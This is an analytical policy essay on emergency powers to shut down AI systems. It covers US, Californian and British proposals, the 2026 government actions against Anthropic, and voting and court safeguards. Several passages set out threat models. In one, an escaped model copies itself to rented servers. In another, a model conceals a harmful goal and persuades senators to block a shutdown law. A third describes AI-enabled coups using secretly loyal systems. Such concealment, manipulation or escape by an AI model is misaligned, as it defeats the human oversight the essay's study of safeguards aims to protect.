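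The proposals also differ on whether states could have their own shutdown power. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan published a revised outline in November that would let stricter state laws stand. Lieu and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

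#### California

California has more to lose from a federal ban than any other state because it is home to several of the largest AI companies. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch. He brought back parts of it in an executive order on 18 September 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked experts to consider a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), but did not require companies to build one.

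Two months later the state published a report written with advice from four experts. It recommends that companies develop shutdown procedures for independent checkers to verify, and that the state have authority "to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

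Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state's shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This is a valuable limit that the Kill Switch Act lacks. It gives a company a strong reason to act on its own, and it makes a politically motivated order harder to disguise, because officials would first have to ask the company to deal with a specific danger. A company could still exploit the limit by agreeing to help and then moving slowly, so a law would need to set a deadline.

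Newsom will leave office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A lawsuit cannot stop an attack in progress, but the prospect of paying for the damage may give companies more reason to build stronger sandboxes than a shutdown power would.

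#### Britain

The first proposal came from Britain in May 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It was backed by 11 MPs and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation. The amendment would let the Secretary of State switch off data centres as well as AI systems. TechRound reports that operators would get notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. They would also have to take part in emergency exercises and install the equipment needed for a shutdown. The government had not accepted the amendment.

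The exercises are the best idea in these proposals. A drill would show whether officials know whom to call, whether the equipment works and which hospitals or banks would lose service, while there is still time to fix any problems. The amendment would also require a data centre to have monitoring and measures to reduce the risk before it could resume work after an incident. This condition suits a dangerous system better than a fixed end date, but an official who decides when the measures are good enough could keep a data centre closed for a long time.

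Switching off a data centre could also cut off access to the websites, payroll records and medical files of thousands of customers, most of whom have no connection with the AI system that caused the problem. Ordering the AI company to shut down the system, or ordering particular chips to be disconnected, would usually do less harm.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in 2025 that the British government lacked the powers it would need in an AI emergency. The 34 proposals in its report, according to TIME, would let ministers restrict public access to a model and make technology companies share information. They would also require companies to report serious AI security incidents and officials to hold regular exercises. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, warned that ministers relying on laws 20 or 50 years old might pull levers and find "that they're not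 really attached to anything".

The legal gap is probably smaller than that. Ministers could already make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, whose seven-day vote and 30-day limit are better safeguards than any in the new proposals. But a regulation written overnight cannot create an off switch that nobody has installed or give officials a company's knowledge of its own model. Shaffer Shane makes a stronger case about these practical needs. Parliament could meet them by requiring reports, equipment and drills, without giving ministers a new power that has no end date.

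Even with these measures in place, Britain could shut down only some of the AI systems used there. American companies develop most of the strongest models used in Britain and can run them on servers abroad. Ministers could order a British data centre to shut down and try to block access from Britain, but a model hosted in Virginia would keep running.

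## Security powers used against AI companies in 2026

While legislators were drafting new shutdown powers, the Trump administration used existing laws against Anthropic. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred its AI model, Claude, from military systems. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline for every customer. Nobody declared an emergency in either case, so the National Emergencies Act did not apply.

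### The contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. The Pentagon did not seem worried at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

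That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

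Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that the military could not do without it.

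Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The four-page memo justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March.

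### The legal basis

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to comply depends on what the government demanded. An order to deliver the existing Claude to the Pentagon before other customers would have been close to the Act's normal use. An order to retrain Claude to do things Anthropic had taught it to refuse would have been much harder to defend, because the company would have had to make a product it did not sell.

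No court has considered the question, because the administration dropped the threat. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Losing that consensus could endanger the Act itself, since most of it lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

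The supply-chain designation rested on two other laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly and doesn't mention an adversary. A company must challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts over essentially one decision.

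Most of these powers are not strictly emergency powers, because officials can use them without finding that an emergency exists. The exception, which Hegseth used, is a provision of the 2018 Act that lets the Secretary act without notifying the company in advance when national security is urgently at stake.

| Law | What officials must find | An emergency power? | Use against Anthropic in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
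| Defense Production Act | The order serves national defence | No | Threatened in February, then dropped |
| Section 3252 | National security requires the exclusion, and no milder step is reasonably available | No | Blocked on 26 March, struck down on 27 August |
| 2018 supply-chain Act | The product poses a supply-chain risk | Only the shortcut on notice | Upheld on 25 September |
| Export Control Reform Act | The technology is essential to national security | No | In force from 12 to 30 June |

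These laws resemble emergency powers in other ways. One official can act within days without a vote in Congress, and judges are reluctant to question national security claims. The laws are also looser than most emergency laws in one respect, because the powers they grant do not depend on an emergency and so do not expire when one ends.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Her evidence included the Pentagon's memo, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

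There was little evidence of an actual danger. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next statement, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk of future updates. Anthropic had sworn evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not dispute this.

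Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which she read as covering covert sabotage rather than open refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon had broken its own rules too. They require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

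The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Under that order, a caterer on a naval base would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company. She rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority by ordering all agencies to stop using its products.

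### The appeals court disagrees

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. The Act covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that manipulating a product does not require a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

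Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. This is the government's best argument, because an army that plans its operations around a model needs to know what the next version will refuse to do. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, had told the judges in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

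The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. The judges were generous to the government here, because Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", and an official who has said so in public is unlikely to change his mind.

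Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the Act as aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that enforces limits on its product could be given that label.

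The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech. Lin pointed to the government's claim in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. If the Pentagon feared this, signing the contract would not have removed its worry, so the refusal cannot be the whole explanation.

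On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

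### The June export controls

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter requiring the company to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off both models for all customers, apparently because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality.

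Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, as HEAL Security explains. For most of the period from 2001 to 2018, American export rules depended on an IEEPA emergency that presidents renewed each year. Congress then put the rules into permanent law, so Lutnick could act without a declared emergency.

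He said he was worried that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). The department acted after another company claimed that it could jailbreak the technology, or get around its safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*.

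Export controls normally stop someone from sending a technology abroad, but this order restricted who could use a model that stayed on the company's servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The government did not publish the order when it took effect, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

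The government first allowed Anthropic to release the technology to certain trusted partners, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days, on 30 June, once Anthropic had added safeguards. The company said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

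### Protecting security or punishing a critic?

The Pentagon had a legitimate complaint. There is a strong case that elected officials should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, because voters can remove a government that misuses its army but not Anthropic's management. Relations had also soured after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took this as a sign that the company might withdraw its software. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

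These are good reasons to change suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. They do not explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from companies whose work for Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. An article in Lawfare took a similar view soon after the announcement. It accepted some of the concerns about Claude as a product but found serious legal problems in what Trump and Hegseth did.

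It is also hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur, because in April, while the lawsuits continued, the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. A real disagreement over control probably started the dispute, and anger at a public refusal probably decided how far the government went. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, which other AI companies negotiating with the Pentagon would have noticed.

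The export order is easier to defend as a security measure because it followed a specific report of a weakness and ended when the company dealt with the problem. But it was much broader than its stated reason required, since it applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy. The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reported jailbreak was serious or whether Commerce would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

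### What stronger limits would have changed

A 30-day expiry date would have ended the Pentagon's designation on 2 April unless someone renewed it. Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation in June, so he almost certainly would have renewed it if he could have done so himself. The same limit would not have affected the export order. A 14-day limit would have ended that order on 26 June, four days before Lutnick withdrew it and perhaps before the new safeguards were ready. Anthropic would also have had less reason to add safeguards if it could wait two weeks for the order to expire.

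Requiring Congress to approve the designation would have been a bigger obstacle. Trump's party controlled both chambers, but some Republicans might have preferred to avoid a vote, and without one the designation would have lapsed. Section 3252 already requires the Pentagon to tell congressional committees which milder measures it considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any, and Congress did not ask for more. Notifying legislators achieves little if ignoring the notice has no consequences. However, members voting on a designation would often have to decide without seeing the secret evidence.

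Fast court review made a difference. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, Lin blocked the orders before her, and the administration then removed the labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But in April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its ruling took 200 days even on an accelerated schedule, and came three weeks after the end of the 180 days the Pentagon had originally allowed for removing Claude from its systems.

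The wording of the 2018 Act decided the case, so a quicker ruling from the same judges would only have let the government win sooner. Anthropic would have had a much better chance if Congress had written "adversary" into that Act, as it did in section 3252. The export law limits judicial review even further, since it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution, but it generally cannot ask a court to strike one down just because the evidence is weak or the order is too broad.

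## Would emergency powers over AI protect a collective response or concentrate power?

People on both sides of this question can cite the June order against Anthropic. The Commerce Department acted about a day after the government received a warning, roughly the speed that supporters of emergency powers want. But it acted against a single company based on another company's claim. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the claim before the order went out.

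### The case for agreeing powers in advance

A government may have only hours to respond when an AI system escapes its developer's control. In September 2026, OpenAI told 31 members of Congress that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert about severe misalignment is genuine, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). Misalignment means a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company is also working towards shutdown procedures that need no human. A legislature cannot take part in a decision that fast, so it has to settle beforehand who decides and on what grounds.

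In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow. He also argues that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Amodei published the essay two days before his company received the Commerce Department's letter.

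Speed alone is a weaker argument for emergency powers than it looks, because the June order shows that officials can already act within a day under an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes. They lacked a plan more than they lacked legal authority, a criticism reflected in the title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

Planning matters most where an order needs equipment or cooperation that nobody can arrange overnight. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. Officials might not know which building the system was running in, and backup generators might keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres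 in two recent events when the grid connection failed. They also criticise current proposals for dwelling on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. That criticism fairly applies to most of this debate, including the arguments about votes and deadlines.

Some critics think the preparation itself is dangerous. An opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that compulsory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, with a built-in way for officials to listen in. A researcher soon found a flaw in it, and the government dropped it. Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), goes further.

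The Clipper comparison would be a strong argument against a government switch that could turn off every company's models, since a foreign spy agency would try hard to gain access to it. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their own services. They mostly have that ability already, and an attacker who gets deep enough into a company's systems can cause an outage with or without a switch.

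#### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis creates the political will. Its main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, a deal to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years before countries agreed to it. Chatham House wants drafters to fix the main duties and the wording early, but to divide the text into modules so that governments can pick the parts that suit the crisis. It also recommends relying on existing enforcement bodies where possible.

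The Kigali example supports writing the text early. It gives less support to enacting a power early, because countries still had to adopt the amendment once they were ready. A legislature could similarly agree on a draft AI bill but wait to pass it until a crisis occurs. That would avoid giving any president a dormant power to misuse, but the legislature would have to vote during the crisis.

For domestic law, Chatham House recommends emergency powers that would take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts and strict transparency rules. Automatic activation would not remove the danger of a dishonest declaration, because somebody would still have to find that the conditions exist. A gauge can trigger a flood emergency by itself, but no instrument yet does the same for an AI system that is hiding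 what it can do.

Early agreement also lets parties settle the terms before they know whom an order will hurt. Any party that might lose the next election has reason to want tight limits. Once a crisis begins, everyone knows which company made the system, who that company's allies are and which party controls the government. Legislators will then tend to judge every clause by its effect on that one case.

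In late 2026, the US Congress already knows who will be president until January 2029 and which AI company he has quarrelled with. It could restore some uncertainty about who would hold a new emergency power by delaying that power until after the next presidential inauguration. But the country would then have to rely on improvised methods for two years, during which AI may advance a great deal. A compromise would be to introduce a very limited power now, such as a three-day pause, and let anything stronger begin in 2029.

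#### An AI system with friends in parliament

When a law is written during a crisis, the AI system it is meant to stop can also influence it. Suppose a popular model has a harmful goal and conceals it. One party's staff find the model very useful for planning campaigns and answering voters. When evidence against the model appears, the model produces persuasive reasons to think that the other party made the evidence up. Its allies need only believe that the accusation is a political trick, even if they know nothing about its goal and wish no one harm. Politicians find that easy to believe when an accusation would hurt them.

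In the US Senate, 41 members can block most bills, so an AI model that kept 41 senators doubtful about an emergency law could stop it from passing. If the power were already law, those senators could stop an official from using it only by getting it repealed or winning a case in court.

This is an advantage of acting early, but the scenario is speculative, and the same persuasion could also undermine a law passed early. A system that can win over 41 senators can probably win over one cabinet secretary, who might then refuse to use the power or use it against a harmless competing system. A law can reduce this risk by letting more than one office start the process. For example, an independent testing agency could ask a court for an order if the secretary did nothing.

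### The case against: rivals and vague triggers

The most obvious danger is that whoever holds the power will switch off an opponent's system and spare a friend's. Rozenshtein writes that in mid-June 2026 the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards could make a cyber weapon usable, but Anthropic said the flaw exposed a few minor weaknesses that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, an order based on danger alone should have covered those models as well.

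Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology-policy group, replies that this sort of favouritism comes from having no proper process. He argues that in June a competitor's private report led to a shutdown behind closed doors, so critics who fear that companies or politicians would capture a new agency are describing what already happens. He wants Congress to create an agency that applies the same procedure to every developer and whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms.

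His argument is good, though Amazon is an awkward example of a competitor. It builds its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. The larger problem, as with the Kill Switch Act, is that officials could keep using the export law instead of the new procedure. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only lawful way to shut down a model on safety grounds.

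Vague wording makes selective use easier. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches, but that it remains "dangerously unclear" who can activate them, what they shut off and when their use is justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. When the public is already that worried, a president who announced that a model had escaped would probably meet little resistance at first.

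Supporters can rightly answer that a legislature is able to settle who decides and what the order covers, and that it will do so more carefully before a crisis than during one. The third point, the trigger, is harder to settle. The AI Kill Switch Act would treat a system that hides its abilities as an incident, and FindLaw asks how anyone would know if models became good at concealment. The same difficulty helps a dishonest official, because a company accused of running a model with hidden abilities cannot easily prove that the model has none.

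The law could deal with this by requiring positive evidence, such as a test result that another laboratory can repeat. Some dangerous models would then go unrestricted because nobody could demonstrate the problem in time. The amount of evidence required should depend on what the order does. A three-day pause on a new release could reasonably rest on a credible suspicion, but a month-long shutdown of a model that hospitals use should require much more evidence.

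### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, and discusses the paper at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

The argument starts from the fact that rulers have always needed soldiers to fire, officials to process orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse or be slow to obey, as some soldiers in Seoul were in 2024. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need to persuade anyone. The paper also considers AI systems with secret loyalties, which someone trains to serve a particular person while they appear to serve the public. Alternatively, a small group might gain sole access to AI far more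 capable than anyone else's and use it to plan a takeover that its opponents could not match.

A shutdown power could help create that sole access. If a president ordered every leading commercial model offline after an incident while the army and the security services kept theirs, journalists, opposition parties, courts and state governments would lose a tool that the executive still had. In 2026 this would be a serious inconvenience. If most analysis, legal work and cyber defence came to depend on AI, the loss could leave them nearly helpless for as long as the order lasted.

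Mature democracies have been very stable, which is the usual objection to such scenarios. Davidson replies in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the reasons for this stability may stop applying. He points to Venezuela, which he calls a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office and gradually removed the checks on his power. He concedes that the most extreme declines have not begun in mature democracies like the United States. Venezuela is also an imperfect case because officers had attempted two coups there in 1992 and the old parties had lost most of their support. It shows that elected leaders can remove checks without AI, but we can learn little from it about how much easier AI would make this. Davidson's point about soldiers is stronger because it does not depend on any historical case. If soldiers' refusal to follow orders has protected democracies, using machines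 that do not refuse weakens that protection.

A shutdown law would be useful to a president at the start of a coup, though he may no longer need it once he has an obedient AI army. Early on, he would need engineers to disconnect servers and company lawyers to tell them to comply, and both are much more likely to cooperate if a statute seems to require it.

A shutdown power might also stop a coup. If a general used AI systems to seize the capital, switching them off might be the fastest way to defeat him. But every bill now in Congress with such a power gives it to the executive branch, where such a coup would most likely start. A coup and a loss of control over AI can also happen together. A leader who replaces his soldiers with AI has to trust it completely, and if it has goals of its own, he will have removed the people who could have stopped it.

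### Two emergencies in a senate of 100

An example shows how hard it is to write one voting rule for both dangers. Suppose a senate has 100 members, 52 from the president's party and 48 from the opposition. The president has a pre-authorised power to switch off an AI system for 30 days. Every senator votes, and a majority is 51 votes.

In the real emergency, a widely used model copies itself to rented servers. The president orders companies to shut down the model and every copy they find. After 30 days, engineers are still finding copies. All 52 senators in the president's party and seven in the opposition want to continue the order, for a total of 59. The other 41 want the model back. Hospitals and employers in their states depend on it, and some of these senators believe the developer's assurance that the danger has passed.

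In the false emergency, the president announces six weeks before an election that a model has escaped, though it has not. The opposition uses this model to run its campaign, while his own party uses a different one. After 30 days his party votes to continue the emergency, 52 to 48.

| Rule | Real emergency: 59 to continue, 41 against | False emergency: 52 to continue, 48 against |
| --- | --- | --- |
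| Continuation by default, with 51 votes needed to end it | Continues | Continues |
| Renewal by simple majority | Continues | Continues |
| Renewal by 60 votes | Ends after 30 days | Ends after 30 days |

Only the 60-vote rule stops the false emergency, but it also lets 41 senators end a response that the country needs. The other two rules give the same results here because the president's party votes as a bloc. They would differ only if a few of its members wavered and neither side had 51 votes.

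Which rule is better depends partly on how often each kind of emergency happens and how bad each mistake is. Suppose ten orders reach a renewal vote, eight of them honest and two false. The 60-vote rule ends both false emergencies and one of the honest responses, while the simple-majority rule ends none. The stricter rule is worth having only if ending one honest response early does less than twice the harm of letting one false emergency continue. Someone who thinks an escaped AI could kill everybody will say it does far more harm than that, while someone who thinks a false emergency could lead to a permanent dictatorship may consider the two harms similar.

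The example also makes the 60-vote rule look more effective than it might be in a real crisis. The rule stops the false emergency only because all 48 opposition senators know or suspect that the president is lying. If the evidence is secret and eight of them are frightened enough to believe him, he gets his 60 votes. Conversely, a real emergency can come to seem false if the shutdown works, because after a month in which nothing terrible happens, it is easy to conclude that there was never much danger.

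Ackerman's rising majorities would work badly in this false emergency. His plan requires only a simple majority at the first vote, which the president would win 52 to 48, and the next vote would come two or three months later, after the election. Even the 60-vote rule would do little about an emergency meant to last 30 days, because the vote comes after 30 days and the opposition would get its model back less than two weeks before polling day.

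### Which remedies work in both cases?

Under a narrow emergency power, the government could only order companies to stop running a particular AI system. It could not use the same declaration to detain people, censor the press or delay an election. Rasser would also match the response to the danger, with a patch and monitoring for a small gap in a model's safeguards, restricted access for a more serious one, and an emergency order only for an acute threat.

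In the false emergency, these limits would stop the president from going further, but he could still switch off the opposition's model, because even a narrow power permits stopping one named system. In the real emergency, a law that applied only to the developer would fail, since the copies are on other companies' servers. The drafters should therefore set tighter limits on what officials may order than on whom they may order to do it.

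Shorter orders would help more against the false emergency. Rasser proposes that an agency spend up to 72 hours checking an urgent claim before imposing a temporary order. An independent check and a written finding would have to follow within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the government missed a deadline. A stricter version would let an official act at once but end the order after 72 hours unless the agency confirmed the danger. The president in the example would then have to produce evidence more than five weeks before the election. The law would also need to forbid a new order based on the same facts, or he could sign one every three days.

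In a real emergency, a short deadline could force the government to let a dangerous model restart before its experts had finished assessing it. Rasser answers that they would only have to check a specific claim against results they already had from testing the model before release. This is plausible for a flaw in a model they have already tested, but checking would be much harder if the model had escaped from a laboratory before any outsider tested it. The agency he would build on, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, so it would need to grow considerably first.

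#### Leaders of both parties

The leaders of both parties can approve an order much faster than a legislature can vote on it. Four or five people can review secret evidence within hours of the order, and their approval does not depend on how many seats each party holds. For the most sensitive covert operations, American presidents can already limit briefings to eight congressional leaders from both parties, though those leaders have no right to veto the operations.

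In the false emergency, the opposition leader would presumably refuse, and the order would end on the first day. But in the real emergency, one leader could mistakenly block the response, whereas 41 people would have to make that mistake under the 60-vote rule. That leader would be an obvious target for the developer's lobbyists and for a persuasive AI system. A government that wanted to abuse the powers could also arrest the opposition leader, as Indira Gandhi's government did to several opposition leaders in 1975, so the law should specify that a leader's absence does not count as approval.

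In the United States, this remedy probably conflicts with *Chadha* as well. If the whole House cannot cancel an executive act by itself, a few congressional leaders almost certainly can't. Congress could get part of the benefit by giving the leaders the evidence immediately and adopting a rule that lets either party's leader force a floor vote within days. Countries without this constitutional problem could go further.

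#### Judges

Court review has a major advantage over any voting rule because a judge is supposed to decide whether the danger exists, while senators can vote for any reason. In an emergency, the attorney general can start foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. A shutdown law could set the same deadline, which is shorter than the 14 days that a federal judge's emergency order can last.

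The judge's finding could also determine how many votes a renewal needs. Extending the order would take 51 senators if a court confirmed the danger and 60 if it did not. In the example, the honest response would continue with its 59 votes, and the false emergency would end because it had only 52. The government would therefore need a supermajority only where there is reason to distrust its account.

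The answer depends on judges who can assess the evidence and are willing to disagree with the president. The ruling on Anthropic's designation was slow, so a shutdown law would need a deadline for the court as well as a narrow definition of the danger. Customers should also be able to sue, because a customer facing ruin has less reason to hold back than a developer that hopes for government contracts. On 23 June 2026 Legion LegalTech, a business that used Anthropic's models, challenged the export order and told the court that losing access threatened its survival.

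#### The government's own systems

None of these limits would deal with a president who switches off everyone else's AI and keeps his own. A shutdown law could require the government to stop using any model it orders a company to withdraw, and to test comparable models from other developers within a set time. An official who wanted to punish one company would then have to give up the company's product and investigate its rivals. An honest government in a real emergency might need an exception, since the most capable model available could be the best tool for finding the copies. A judge could grant an exception for that task.

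Emergencies also lead governments to adopt new AI systems, which can do lasting harm. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives contact-tracing apps, expanded predictive policing and automated refusals of benefits as examples of tools that can become routine after a crisis ends. It recommends sunset clauses that switch off such systems automatically, review boards that can withdraw permission, and public reports on how the state uses AI. The boards would matter most for systems that replace soldiers or police, because a leader who planned to keep power could ignore an expiry date if the machines obeyed only him.

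Davidson and his co-authors therefore want safeguards in the AI systems as well as in the law. They say government AI should refuse to help with a coup, outside experts should check it for secret loyalties, and more than one institution should have access to the most capable models. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could partly replace the check that soldiers provide when they hesitate to obey. But someone has to decide what counts as unlawful, and whoever controls the training could change that definition, so auditors would need to examine the system again after every update.

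#### An inquiry afterwards

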